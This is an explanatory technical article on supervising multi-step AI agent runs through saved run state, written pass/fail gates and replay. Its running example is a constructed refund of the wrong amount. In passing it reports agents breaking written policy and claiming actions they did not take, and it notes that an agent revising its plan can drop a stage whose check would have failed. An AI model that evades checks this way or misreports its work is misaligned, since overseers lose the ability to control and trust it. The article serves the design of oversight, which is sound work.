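# Stage Checkpoints, Pass/Fail Criteria and Replay in Multi-Step AI Agent Runs

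## Agent runs, and why their intermediate stages are checked

Stage checkpoints, pass/fail criteria and replay are techniques for supervising AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps. Developers who use them divide the task into named stages, save the state of the work at the end of a stage, and let the next stage begin only if the output meets a written rule. If the work fails, they can repeat all or part of it from the saved material to find out why. The techniques are older than language models, but their use on agents is recent, and much of the evidence comes from 2026 preprints based on small sets of tasks, which the researchers had often built themselves.

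### Agents, harnesses and traces

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To act on anything, it needs ordinary software around it, called the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the harness as the layer between the model and its environment. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as a database search or a payment service. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names one tool and supplies its arguments. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or steps. A language model that chooses actions in such a loop is called an agent.

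An agent's score depends on the harness as well as the model. For example, Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison on 50 mobile programming tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. Those percentages amount to only one and six successes, and the comparison did not equalise computing effort.

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from first input to final result, and its trace is the recorded sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls this record a trajectory and says each step should include the model's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action the harness carried out, and the result. Runs in which an agent repairs a software project often exceed 40 steps, and the trace of a long task can pass 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that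 models read and write), most of them irrelevant to any particular failure.

### A refund of the wrong amount

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer support requests, and a customer asks for a refund on order 4417, a $38 item. The run has five stages.

| Stage | What happens | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the request | The agent identifies a refund request for order 4417 | Yes |
| 2. Look up the order | The database returns the order, with a price of $38 | Yes |
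| 3. Plan | The agent takes the order number for the amount and plans to refund $4,417 | No |
| 4. Issue the refund | The agent asks the payment service for $4,417, and the call succeeds | No |
| 5. Report to the customer | The agent sends a polite message about the refund | In tone only |

This constructed example is based on an incident in the test set from *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), where an agent with an unguarded payment tool issues a refund "sized to order id". The amounts and the five stages are invented for illustration. No tool returns an error, and someone who read only the last message would have no reason to look further.

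### What a check at the end leaves out

A careful evaluator would check the outcome of a run rather than rely on the agent's last message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the outcome from the transcript. An agent may write that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide's example evaluation for a refund agent checks for a support ticket with the status "resolved", a refund with the status "processed", and a payment call for no more than $100. The $4,417 refund meets both status conditions but exceeds the limit. A check after the run can therefore catch this fault if someone thought of the right condition in advance. But by then the money has left the account, and the result doesn't show whether the fault was in the lookup, the plan or the payment code.

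The cause of a failure is harder to find when its effects appear many steps later. Huo and colleagues describe runs in which a wrong decision at step 7 becomes visible only at step 50, after many later decisions have built on it. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), a benchmark built from telemetry logs, compared checks on the final answer with a fuller audit of the tools and records behind it, for 216 failed runs. The final-answer checks identified all of a run's recorded failures in 14 cases, or 6.5%. The gap is wide, though the share depends on how finely the benchmark divides a task into obligations, since a longer list makes a complete match rarer.

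An agent can also reach the right end state by unacceptable means. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examines runs on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written company policy. The paper counts a success only if the agent also complied with the policy, described it correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported retrieved data accurately, respected the customer's stated wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the original successes failed at least one of these conditions, depending on the model and the domain. In the retail tasks, the success rate fell from 0.79 to 0.58 for GPT-5, from 0.61 to 0.27 for Kimi-K2-Thinking, and from 0.68 to 0.16 for Mistral-Large-3, which dropped from above Kimi to below it.

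I would not read those percentages as rates of serious misconduct.

The conditions give a misquoted fare rule the same weight as an unauthorised payment. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents tested, although a human check of 150 of its verdicts confirmed 89.3% of them. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar result for an older model. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, 48 broke at least one procedural rule. This result calls for similar caution, because one of those rules forbade the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. The agent did so in 128 of 140 runs, and this does not necessarily affect the customer.

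Final scores also hide near misses. *EAIR* (2026) studied agents that work together on business tasks. In one workflow, later agents intercepted 60 episodes with signs of drifting content, 62.5% of the total, before the customer saw anything. Thirty-five of these interceptions happened when the sales representative decided whether to send. An evaluator who saw only what reached the customer would not know how much depended on that decision.

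Failed runs also differ in how much they got right. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long computer tasks, the best agent at publication in June completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. A pass/fail score gives zero both to an agent that achieved nothing and to one that skipped a final verification. *AgentLens* (2026) found that 54.9% of failed programming runs had stayed close to a process known to work. It also uses the term "Lucky Pass" for a run that passes despite a poor process.

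Anthropic found that tests requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls are too brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. It advises that grading what the agent produced is often better than grading the path it took. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, failed a flight-booking task as written after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Stage checks can be consistent with this advice if they test what a stage produced and not how the agent produced it. For example, a rule that the planned refund must equal the $38 price on the order does not restrict how the agent arrives at that amount. Such checks are still somewhat rigid, because dividing a run into stages assumes that the work will pass through them.

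### What saved state, criteria and replay add to a log

A log of the refund run contains the price, the faulty plan and the payment. But Chawla and Koul observe that neither tracing tools nor scoring tools let a developer change one component of a recorded run, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the failure goes away.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the run's state that the harness can use to restore the run. A checkpoint from the end of the lookup lets the agent plan again from the correct price without repeating the earlier work. A log entry that records the price is not enough to restore that state.

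A criterion is a written rule by which a stage's output passes or fails. Ordinary logs lack such a standard. Cao and colleagues note that they record which tools an agent called and with which arguments, but not whether the agent's statements agreed with the data it had seen. A log can show the planned amount of $4,417, for example, but someone still has to compare it with the order. The criterion becomes a gate when the harness makes that comparison before the payment stage and stops the run on a mismatch.

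Replay means running the harness again with recorded results in place of some or all of the live calls. It lets developers experiment on a past failure. For example, a developer could add a spending limit to the payment tool, feed it the recorded request for $4,417, and see whether the new code rejects it.

Existing systems often have one of these parts without the others. *QuantumNovelty* (2026), a pipeline that reviews quantum papers and patents, can write a checkpoint after a chosen stage and stop so that a person can inspect the work. However, its automatic verdict depends only on whether the stage's program exited without an error code, a test that the refund run would pass at every stage. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, checks every stage with hidden tests at a "stage gate", but the agent is not told when it fails and continues from its own faulty code. This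 is reasonable for measuring performance but does not prevent errors from carrying into later stages. *ProgramGym* (2026), whose agents reproduce existing programs, combines saved state with enforcement. Its harness accepts a stage only after machine checks, and if an implementation fails them, the harness restores the workspace to the version from the start of the round.

### Three meanings of "checkpoint"

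In machine learning, a checkpoint usually means a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The documentation for TensorFlow, a software library for building models, describes a checkpoint as containing the exact value of every parameter but no description of the computation that uses them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a "newer Mythos Preview checkpoint", meaning a later version of Anthropic's model, had completed both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

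People who build harnesses use "checkpoint" to mean saved run state. Gertler and colleagues give the example of a research agent that checkpoints after each research stage and resumes from its saved notes. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) uses the word in a similar way, for the position from which a benchmark starts an agent partway through a task, including the state of the environment, the visible history and the budget for that stage.

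Finally, many benchmarks use "checkpoint" to mean a scored intermediate goal. *OSWorld 2.0* averages 27.25 such checkpoints per task, and its scoring programs check for all of them in the computer's final state, in no fixed order. An agent can meet every one even if nobody saved a state to return to.

Restoring a model's weights does not restore an agent's progress on a half-finished refund. If the refund's saved state is restored under a different version of the model, the agent may follow a different plan. From here on, "checkpoint" means saved run state, and "milestone check" means a scored goal in a benchmark.

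### Where the techniques come from

The practice of saving state comes from databases and scientific computing. A database writes checkpoints so that after a crash it can recover from a recent consistent state instead of working through its whole log. Programs that run for days on supercomputers save their memory at intervals, because one of the machine's many parts may well break before they finish. Workflow engines applied the idea to long business processes. AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP01 Design workflows in stages with incremental recovery* recommends one such engine, Step Functions, for agents. Step Functions saves the state of a process at every transition and can restart a failed process without repeating the completed steps. The guidance also advises developers to validate each stage's output before the next stage begins.

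Replay comes from debugging. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a tool that began at Mozilla. It records every unpredictable input from outside a program, mainly the operating system's responses and the timing of interruptions, then runs the program again with those inputs. The second run matches the first if every such input was recorded, because processors are mostly deterministic. A language model's output can vary for the same input, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so Chawla and Koul treat each model response as an outside input and record it.

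Gates have a precedent in engineering reviews, where reviewers must approve a design before construction starts. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) applies the same order to programming agents, whose specifications and plans must pass a gate before they write code. *VReAct* (2026) uses the V-model from systems engineering, which pairs each level of design with its own tests. It runs eleven automatic checks on an agent's plan and seven on its answer. Nine of the eleven plan checks concern structure, such as whether the steps refer to one another correctly and whether the tools exist, so a plan to refund $4,417 could pass all nine even if the refund were wrong.

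## What a checkpoint saves and where a stage ends

A developer who wants to save an agent's progress has to decide what to copy and when. The checkpoint needs to contain enough for the harness to continue the run from it. If someone is going to judge the work, the developer also needs to save the checkpoint when the agent has finished a piece of it.

### Layers of state

The state of a run is spread across five layers. The model has access only to its input: the instructions, the messages and tool results so far, and any summary that the harness has put in place of older messages. The harness keeps its own data, such as the position in the workflow, variable values, and the tokens, money and time used so far. Much of the agent's work is in its workspace files. Programs the agent started may still be running, with data in memory and open network connections. The outside world is everything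 else the run depends on or changes, such as databases, payment services and mailboxes.

In the refund example, the layers would hold the following after the planning stage and before the payment.

| Layer | Contents after planning |
|---|---|
| What the model sees | The customer's request, the order record with its price of $38, and the plan to refund $4,417 |
| What the harness keeps | Next stage: issue the refund. Order number 4417, price 38, refund amount 4417. Tokens and time used |
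| Files | A case note with the plan, if the agent writes one |
| Running processes | Perhaps a logged-in session with the payment service |
| Outside world | The shop still has the money, and the customer is waiting |

The wrong amount is now in the model's messages, in the harness's variables and possibly in a file. If a developer corrects only the variable, the model may copy $4,417 from its earlier plan into the payment call. A checkpoint saved now would also contain the faulty plan, so replanning still has to start from the end of the lookup.

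### Which layers existing systems save

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 checkpoint systems and sorted them by the main layer each restores. Five of them, including LangGraph and CrewAI, restore what the agent framework manages, such as the conversation, task outputs and workflow progress. Four coding or general-purpose agents, including Cline and Claude Code, restore project files. The other three, including the cloud service E2B, restore a whole sandbox (the isolated environment where an agent's commands run) with its memory and running programs. None of these approaches returns the outside world to its earlier state.

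The table shows the five systems the survey describes in detail. The last row adds Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, as described in the institute's documentation, *Agent Checkpointing*.

| System | What it saves | When it saves | How long it keeps checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results, pending work | After each superstep | No default limit |
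| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs, agents' memory | After each completed task, by default | Optional maximum number |
| Hermes | Project files | Before file changes and commands it recognises as destructive | 20 per project and 500 MB in total, by default |
| Cline | Project files, linked to a place in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands | No default limit |
| E2B | Files, memory and running processes | When the developer's code requests it | Until someone deletes them |
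| Inspect | Agent's registered values, event history, chosen directories | Every 500,000 tokens, by default | Until the evaluation completes successfully, by default |

Wu and colleagues call the set of components that a checkpoint covers K. A restore returns the components in K to their saved state. The other components may keep their current state, restart, or come from another source, and the restore leaves the outside world as it is. The restored run can therefore combine parts from different moments, and the checkpoint alone is not enough to tell whether they are still compatible. Cline lets users create such a combination deliberately by restoring the files without the task history, or the history without the files.

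Files and running processes are particularly hard to separate. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that if a process keeps running while its files are rolled back, it still has contents in memory that are no longer on disk. Their system pairs a copy of the processes with the matching version of the files, and on a restore it switches the files before resuming the processes. *Planarian* (2026) also saves both. It copies the process tree with CRIU, a Linux tool for saving running programs, and the files with ZFS file system snapshots.

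Other developers avoid the problem by making sure that no process has to survive from one action to the next. *TenonAgent* (2026) sets out the conditions for this kind of recovery. The software outside the sandbox must hold the conversation and the workflow's progress, and every action must run as a fresh process. Anything that a later action needs must be in designated directories. The last action and all the processes it started must have ended, with their results recorded. If an agent starts a background server, TenonAgent does not attempt this recovery and leaves the sandbox running.

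### How Inspect makes and restores a checkpoint

Inspect's checkpoints let an evaluation that lasts hours or days survive a crash. The evaluator has to switch them on, and the agent's code has to support them.

1. The evaluator chooses a trigger, which can be a number of turns, a length of time or a number of tokens. The default is 500,000 tokens, counted over the run's total use. The evaluator can also leave the decision entirely to the agent's code.
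2. At the end of each turn, the agent's code signals to Inspect, which checks whether a checkpoint is due. Inspect never interrupts a turn, so a ten-minute tool call delays the checkpoint until the call returns.
3. When a checkpoint is due, Inspect writes out the values that the agent has registered, the run's event history and its stored data. It then copies the chosen directories from the sandbox. By default this is the user's home directory.
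4. Inspect writes a numbered checkpoint file. A later attempt can use the checkpoint only if this file exists. If the evaluation crashes before this point, Inspect discards the partial copies when it resumes.
5. Inspect adds an event to the evaluation's log with the trigger, the turn, the duration, the size and the identifiers of the copies.
6. When the evaluator retries after a crash, Inspect starts a fresh sandbox, runs its setup script and puts the saved directories back. It returns the registered values to the agent, which continues from the most recent complete checkpoint.

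Developers who write their own agent have to register each variable that Inspect should save. Any variable they forget to register will start afresh after a crash.

According to UK AISI, Inspect also does not save running programs, open connections or side effects, and it always leaves out directories named `.cache`. Some files make a run impossible to resume, such as a named pipe (a special file through which programs exchange data) that the agent creates inside a saved directory. A failed checkpoint produces a warning, but the run continues unless the evaluator has set a maximum number of failures, because the documentation treats durability as "a nicety, not a correctness requirement".

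When a run resumes after a crash, Inspect restores its overall use of tokens, money, turns and time, excluding the time between the crash and the restart. It does not restore limits on smaller parts of the run, so an agent with such a limit could get more resources than it would have had without the crash. This matters if evaluators compare its score with scores from uninterrupted runs.

The defaults suit crash recovery better than the study of stages. A refund run would probably end long before using 500,000 tokens, so Inspect would save no checkpoints. In a longer evaluation, Inspect would delete the checkpoints after successful completion. An evaluation can complete even if the agent refunded the wrong amount, so an evaluator who wants to examine that case needs to choose the "retain" setting beforehand.

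### LangGraph, DBOS and NormCode

LangGraph, a library from LangChain, represents a workflow as a graph. Each node does one piece of work, such as a model call. In each superstep, LangGraph runs all the nodes that are due, in parallel if there are several, and then saves the state. LangChain's *Checkpointers* gives the example of a graph with two nodes, A and B, that run one after the other and produce four checkpoints: an empty one at the start, one with the user's input, one after A and one after B.

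Each LangGraph checkpoint contains the current values of the workflow's variables, the names of the nodes due next, a step number and a reference to the previous checkpoint. In a refund workflow with one node per stage, the checkpoint after planning would contain the refund amount, $4,417, and list the payment node as next. A developer can restart from any of these checkpoints. If they edit the saved amount, LangGraph creates a new checkpoint and leaves the original unchanged.

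Developers also choose how promptly LangGraph saves. The "sync" mode finishes writing each checkpoint before the next step starts. The "async" mode writes while the next step runs, so a crash can occasionally lose a checkpoint. The "exit" mode saves only when the graph finishes, fails or pauses for a person. A refund run that finished without pausing in this mode would leave no checkpoint from the end of planning.

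DBOS, a library for programs that have to survive crashes, saves the result of each step instead of a snapshot of all the variables. In DBOS's *Workflows*, the developer marks one function as the workflow and the functions it calls as steps. After a crash, DBOS runs the workflow function again from the beginning. Before each step, it checks its database for a saved output. If it finds one, it uses that output and skips the step; otherwise it runs the step. For the refund, DBOS would skip the first three stages, recover the planned amount from the third, and continue with the payment.

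This procedure works only if the workflow function calls the same steps in the same order whenever the steps return the same results. The developer must therefore put anything unpredictable, such as a model call or a clock reading, inside a step. The saved output omits anything that a step changed but did not return, such as a file on disk. DBOS's *Observability & Reproducibility* describes a "fork" operation for debugging, which restarts a workflow from a completed step using the saved results of the earlier steps.

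*NormCode* is a language for writing agent plans in which every step sees only the inputs that the plan gives it. Guan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NormCode*, describe software that runs such a plan in cycles. In each cycle it executes the steps whose inputs are ready. It then saves the status of every step, the data and the working storage to a database. Developers who change the plan before they resume can choose between three modes:

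- PATCH, the default, repeats the steps whose definitions have changed and keeps saved results that are still valid.
- OVERWRITE uses the checkpoint as it stands.
- FILL_GAPS adds only data that the checkpoint lacks.

Suppose a developer rewrites the refund's planning step so that it copies the price from the order. PATCH would run the new step on the saved order, whereas OVERWRITE would restore the plan for $4,417. The evidence for these checkpoints comes from the system's developers, who used it to pause and resume a plan of about 50 steps over several sessions but did not compare the three modes.

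Products also differ in what they treat as completed work. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) compares their documentation. According to its documentation, CrewAI resumes without repeating completed work. In LlamaIndex Workflows, a step that waits for an outside event restarts from the beginning when the event arrives, and the developer has to make sure that repeating it does no harm. A developer who moved a refund workflow between the two would get no warning of this difference.

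### The cost of keeping checkpoints

By default, LangGraph writes the full value of every variable after every superstep. If a conversation grows by one message per superstep, LangGraph will have stored 20,100 messages after 200 supersteps, although only 200 of them are distinct. LangChain offers an alternative, still in beta, that stores only the changes. With this option, LangGraph has to work back through earlier records to the last full copy to load a checkpoint. If a developer has deleted some of those records to save space, the conversation can come back empty without an error message.

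Copying a running process takes longer than copying files. Dong and colleagues measured this on software repair tasks in which an agent explored many alternatives. Each step changed an average of 12.2% of the process memory but only about 0.005% of the files. A checkpoint took 1,072 milliseconds in E2B, which they hosted themselves, and about 11 milliseconds in DeltaBox, which stores only the changes. A baseline that didn't save processes took 14.2 seconds per restore because it had to restart the agent and repeat its earlier actions. These are the developers' measurements of their own system, but the small size of the changes explains why frequent checkpoints can be practical.

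Inspect stores only changed file data by default. It also limits each transfer out of a sandbox to 4 GiB. For runs that keep rewriting large files, evaluators can choose complete archives instead, which Inspect does not encrypt.

AWS's *AGENTREL03-BP03 Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery* recommends that developers delete checkpoints once a workflow succeeds and set an expiry time for workflows that never finish. That is sensible if checkpoints are only used for recovery. But a shop that discovers the $4,417 refund a month later would want the state from the end of planning, which would have been deleted because the workflow succeeded. The shop would have to base its retention period on how long such faults take to surface, and would still need a way to show that nobody had altered the files.

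### Fixed intervals and meaningful boundaries

For crash recovery, the usual question is whether a checkpoint saves more time than it costs. Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *RippleCP*, define its value as

A = J(skip) − J(checkpoint),

where J is the expected cost of recovery after a later failure, including the cost of making the checkpoint. They measured this on 12 programming tasks. For each task they brought an agent to the same point of failure, then let it recover with and without a given checkpoint, for a total of 106 recoveries.

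The first checkpoint in a run saved 100.0 seconds on average. A second one, a step later, saved −1.1 seconds (95% interval −9.5 to 8.4), so it had no measurable benefit. Estimating its saving from elapsed work would have given 41.8 seconds, the time the agent originally spent on the step. That estimate is wrong because an agent that resumes from an earlier point works out a solution again instead of repeating its old steps, and here it needed about as long from either checkpoint.

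The runs had only three or four steps, with almost three quarters of the work in the first, and all used the same model. The result may not hold for long runs with several steps that each take a lot of work. It also covers only recovery time. In the refund run, a checkpoint after the lookup would only avoid repeating a quick database query, but a developer would still want it to test the planning stage on its own.

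Checkpoints at fixed intervals are often unsuitable for pass/fail checks. A checkpoint every 15 minutes or every 500,000 tokens may fall in the middle of planning. The harness can resume from it, but can't check whether the planned refund equals the order price when the plan is only half finished. By default, CrewAI saves when a task is complete, which avoids this problem if the developer has defined the tasks sensibly.

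LangGraph's supersteps may or may not match a task's stages, depending on how the graph is built. A graph with one node for each of the five refund stages gives five useful boundaries. If the graph instead has one node that calls the model and another that runs tools, LangGraph saves after every model call and every round of tool calls, regardless of what the agent has finished.

*QuantumNovelty* makes stages explicit by giving each one a name, its own numbered output folder, and a small record that marks it as running, done or failed. The operator can resume from a named stage or force a finished one to run again. *Learning to Choose* (2026) places what it calls "semantic checkpoints" between agents in a pipeline. These score how similar one agent's output is in meaning to the next one's, and block the transition or issue a warning if the score is too low. They apply a criterion at a meaningful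 boundary but do not themselves save any state.

A meaningful stage boundary is useful for replay only if the harness can restore the run from that point. *SPROUT* (2026), a method for training programming agents, resumes only from points where every tool call in the turn has finished and the saved files match the saved conversation. A stage should therefore end when its output is complete, the calls that produced it have returned, and the harness can save the messages and files from the same moment. Developers can combine these checkpoints with ones taken at regular intervals. For example, Inspect lets an agent's code request a checkpoint at the end of a stage even when a token-based trigger is also active.

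### Loops, parallel sub-agents and revised plans

Suppose a gate rejects the refund plan twice, so the agent enters the planning stage three times. The stage then has three outputs, and each needs its own number and verdict. LangGraph's step numbers distinguish the visits, but a search by name can still return the wrong one. LangChain's example code for finding the checkpoint before a named node takes the first match from a list ordered newest first, so in a loop it returns the checkpoint before the last visit. If each new plan also overwrites the refund amount, the latest checkpoint contains only the last figure, and a developer has to go back to an earlier checkpoint to find the $4,417.

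Parallel work makes it harder to define where a stage ends. The shop's agent might use one sub-agent to look up the order and another to check the refund policy. If both run in the same superstep, LangGraph makes a full checkpoint only after both have finished. If one fails, LangGraph keeps the other's result and does not repeat that work when the run resumes, but a developer cannot return to the point when only one had finished. DBOS has to match each saved output to the right step, so it requires parallel steps to start in a fixed order or to have numbers reserved in advance. DBOS can also run each sub-agent as a separate workflow.

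*Agent libOS* (2026) saves an agent and all its sub-agents together, including their messages and pending model actions, but leaves out some tasks that are still active. The definition of a stage can cover all of these arrangements if each sub-agent has its own stage and the parent stage ends when all the sub-agents have finished. A checkpoint at the end of one sub-agent's stage may still include another's half-finished edit to a shared file, unless each sub-agent works in its own directory.

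The hardest case is an agent that changes its plan. After the lookup, the agent might learn that somebody else paid for the item and add a stage to ask a manager. If the harness identifies stages by position, stage 4 now refers to the question to the manager instead of the payment. NormCode numbers its steps by their position in the plan. Guan and colleagues claim these numbers survive changes to the plan, but warn that manual edits can break the dependencies between steps. DBOS can handle a revised plan if a step saves the plan as its output, because the workflow will read the same plan after a crash and call the same steps.

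When an agent revises its plan, the harness can treat the revision as the end of the current stage. It saves the old plan with its verdict, or marks it as abandoned, and gives the new stages names that the old plan did not use. This keeps the record readable but gives the agent some control over which checks it faces, because a revised plan might leave out the stage that would have failed. For actions such as payments, the developer should define the stage before the action in the harness, where the agent cannot remove it.

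## Pass/fail criteria for plans and for results

A checkpoint at the end of planning lets the harness stop the $4,417 refund, but the harness also needs a rule for when to do so. "The refund should be reasonable" is too vague, since two reviewers could disagree about the same plan. A criterion is explicit if the developer wrote it before the run, it specifies the evidence that decides the verdict, and a second person with that evidence would reach the same verdict.

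Writing the rule first keeps the result from influencing the standard. The other two conditions are harder to meet. Im (2026) recorded 2,160 customer-service episodes on τ²-bench for *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. Im and a second person read 120 of them alongside the company's written policy. They agreed on whether the agent had complied in 65% of cases, and in 74% after meeting to settle what "compliant" meant. In some experimental conditions, a second model also checked the agent's planned changes to the database, but it read only a digest of the evidence. In the episodes Im traced, the digest omitted the order's status and the customer's authentication, so the model rejected valid requests.

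### Kinds of criterion, from cheap to costly

| Kind of criterion | Example for the refund | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | The amount is a positive number of dollars | $4,417 is a positive number of dollars |
| Predicate on a file or database | Order 4417 exists and has no earlier refund | Any wrong amount |
| Consistency check | The planned amount equals the price in the order record | An order that doesn't qualify for a refund |
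| Judge with a rubric | The message gives the customer the right amount and an arrival date | A fluent message with the wrong date |
| Human review | The customer's reason falls under the returns policy | Whatever a hurried reviewer overlooks |

The first three kinds run as ordinary code and use almost no compute. A consistency check needs two independent sources, so the harness should take the price from the database rather than from the agent's notes, which may repeat the same mistake. A threshold on the model's numerical confidence could also serve as a criterion, but it gives a second person no evidence to check.

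A judge can be cheap too. In Im's study, having a small model judge all 2,160 episodes twice, with the policy document in its input, cost $5.10, or about a quarter of a cent per episode. People cost far more. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 programming problems in an audit described below. It therefore makes sense to run the code checks first and send a judge or a person only the work that passes them.

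### Four senses in which a plan can be valid

Developers can check a plan before the agent has done anything irreversible. But "the plan is valid" can mean four different things:

- **Well-formed:** the harness can read the plan, its steps refer to one another correctly, and the tools it names exist.
- **Executable:** each step's preconditions hold when the agent reaches it.
- **Sufficient:** if every step succeeds, the goal is met.
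- **Permitted:** no step breaks a rule that applies to the agent.

Classical planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, has a precise method for the second and third. The developer describes the world as a set of facts, *s*. Each action *a* has a set of facts it needs, pre(*a*), a set it makes true, add(*a*), and a set it makes false, del(*a*). The validator allows an action only if

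pre(a) ⊆ s,

which means that everything the action needs is currently true. It then works out the new state,

s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a),

and moves to the next action. The plan passes if every action was allowed in its turn and the final state contains all the facts in the goal.

Suppose the refund agent has looked up the order and written a three-step plan. At the start, "order found" and "refund owed" are true. The goal is to make "money sent" and "customer informed" true.

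| Step | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that the order qualifies | Order found | Eligibility confirmed | – |
| 2. Pay the refund | Eligibility confirmed, refund owed | Money sent | Refund owed |
| 3. Write to the customer | Money sent | Customer informed | – |

The validator accepts this plan. If the agent swapped the first two steps, the validator would reject the payment because nobody had confirmed eligibility. A plan with two payments would fail at the second payment because the first would make "refund owed" false. If the agent left out the message, every step would still be executable, but the plan would be insufficient because the final state would lack "customer informed".

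The validator can check a plan only against the developer's description of each action. It also treats every action as having its stated effects, but in a real run the order may fail the eligibility check. The harness should therefore check each step's preconditions again when the agent reaches it.

The plan to refund $4,417 is well-formed, because the payment tool exists and 4417 is a number. It is executable, because no precondition involves the amount. It is sufficient if the developer wrote the goal as "money sent", but not if the goal is "the customer has received $38 for order 4417". It isn't permitted if the shop has a rule against refunding more than the customer paid.

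One line would have caught the fault:

`plan.refund_amount == order.price`

The first value comes from the agent's plan and the second from the order record, so anyone with both gets the same answer.

If the customer used a coupon and paid $30 for the $38 item, the rule rejects the correct refund and accepts one that is $8 too high. A developer could instead require the refund to be above zero and no more than the customer paid, minus any earlier refunds. This permits partial refunds and still rejects a refund of $4,417, but it would also accept $3.80 from an agent that had misplaced the decimal point, so the shop has to decide which of these errors it prefers.

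Permission has to be judged separately because a plan can satisfy the other three senses and still break a rule. In Im's example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent calls the cancellation tool, the call succeeds, and the customer gets what they asked for, but the agent should have refused.

### VReAct's checks on plans and answers

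*VReAct* tries several of these checks on a working agent. It counts a check as verification only if it meets four conditions. A component other than the one that produced the work must give the verdict, and the harness must enforce it. Each check must concern one level of the task, so that a rejection shows where the fault arose. Rejections must be limited in number, and when the limit is reached, the agent declines to answer and the harness reports which level failed.

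VReAct uses "gate" for an individual check that runs as ordinary code. Nine of its eleven plan gates test whether the plan is well-formed:

- The harness can parse the plan, and its length is within limits.
- No subtask appears twice.
- No subtask refers to itself, to a later subtask or to one that doesn't exist.
- The plan has a proper final step.
- Each subtask states what type of result would complete it.
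- The tools exist.

The other two apply only to arithmetic questions and check that the calculation is a single expression and uses the numbers in the question.

The first six of the seven answer gates check that an answer exists, isn't empty, isn't a phrase such as "unknown", isn't a tool's error message, has the expected type and, for a comparison, is one of the alternatives offered. The seventh, which is optional, checks whether the answer appears in the text the agent retrieved.

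Two judges check what the gates can't. One reads the plan and decides whether its steps would answer the question if they all succeeded, which is the sufficiency test. The other decides whether the evidence supports the answer. Neither the gates nor the judges check whether a plan is permitted, but this hardly matters here because the agent only searches and reads.

The pilot study compared five configurations on five questions that each require four linked facts, with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in every role. The verified configurations also had three loop controls, called guards: the harness answers a repeated action from its cache, ends the run after too many unreadable outputs, and shortens long search results.

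| Configuration | Runs | Correct | No answer | Cut off by the model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Plain agent with a planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Guards and gates, no planner | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Guards and gates, with a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Guards, gates and judges, with a planner | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The gates may account for little of the difference between zero and eight correct answers. The guard against repeated actions might be enough to stop an agent that keeps making the same search until its budget runs out, and the pilot did not test the guards and gates separately. The ten runs also provide less evidence than ten independent runs would, because the paper reports that the second pass over the questions exactly reproduced the first for the third and fourth configurations. If so, the eight successes were four questions answered correctly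 twice, but an exact repeat could not produce the odd number of successes reported for the fourth configuration.

Gates rejected work 24 times, and eight of those rejections led to a different answer that then passed. Judges rejected work three times, and one rejection led to a different answer that passed. The answers that passed may still have been wrong. The judge's one successful rejection came after an agent submitted the placeholder `finish[...]` as its answer and all seven gates let it through. Adding a gate for that error took three lines of code. The paper recommends using judges during development to find errors that gates can then check for, and keeping them in operation only for questions of meaning that code can't settle.

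The plan judge was less useful. It rejected all five plans it reviewed because they could not guarantee what a search would return, which no plan can do. The harness then stopped planning and treated the question as a single task, with the same results as the third configuration. The rejections may have helped, since only one of the 12 runs that carried out a plan succeeded.

One of those plans shows why the structural gates were not enough. The question asked for the son of the navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The agent correctly found Esparza's birthplace, Guadalajara. Its second step looked for a navigator and returned the wrong person. The third step was to find who had explored the east coast of "the region" in the second step's result. That step was not executable, in the terms above, because it needed a region and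 the result was a person. The agent still answered "James Cook", then ran out of budget on the fourth step. Every gate passed because each result was non-empty, had the type its own step expected and appeared in the retrieved text. The pilot had no gate to compare the type the third step needed with the type the second step returned. Such a gate would have stopped the run there without a model call.

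The model was also too weak to show how the checks handle convincing mistakes. None of the 47 runs ended in a confident wrong answer. Larger models did produce such answers in a few informal runs, and the answer judge rejected some that had passed every gate.

### Milestone checks in workplace benchmarks

Benchmarks apply criteria to stages after the run ends, so their checks affect the score but can't stop the agent. TheAgentCompany, an influential early example published by Xu and colleagues in 2024, simulates a small software company with a document store, a chat service, a project tracker and a code repository, and sets 175 tasks with milestone checks. The best agent at the time, based on Claude 3.5, completed 24% of the tasks and scored about 34% with partial credit.

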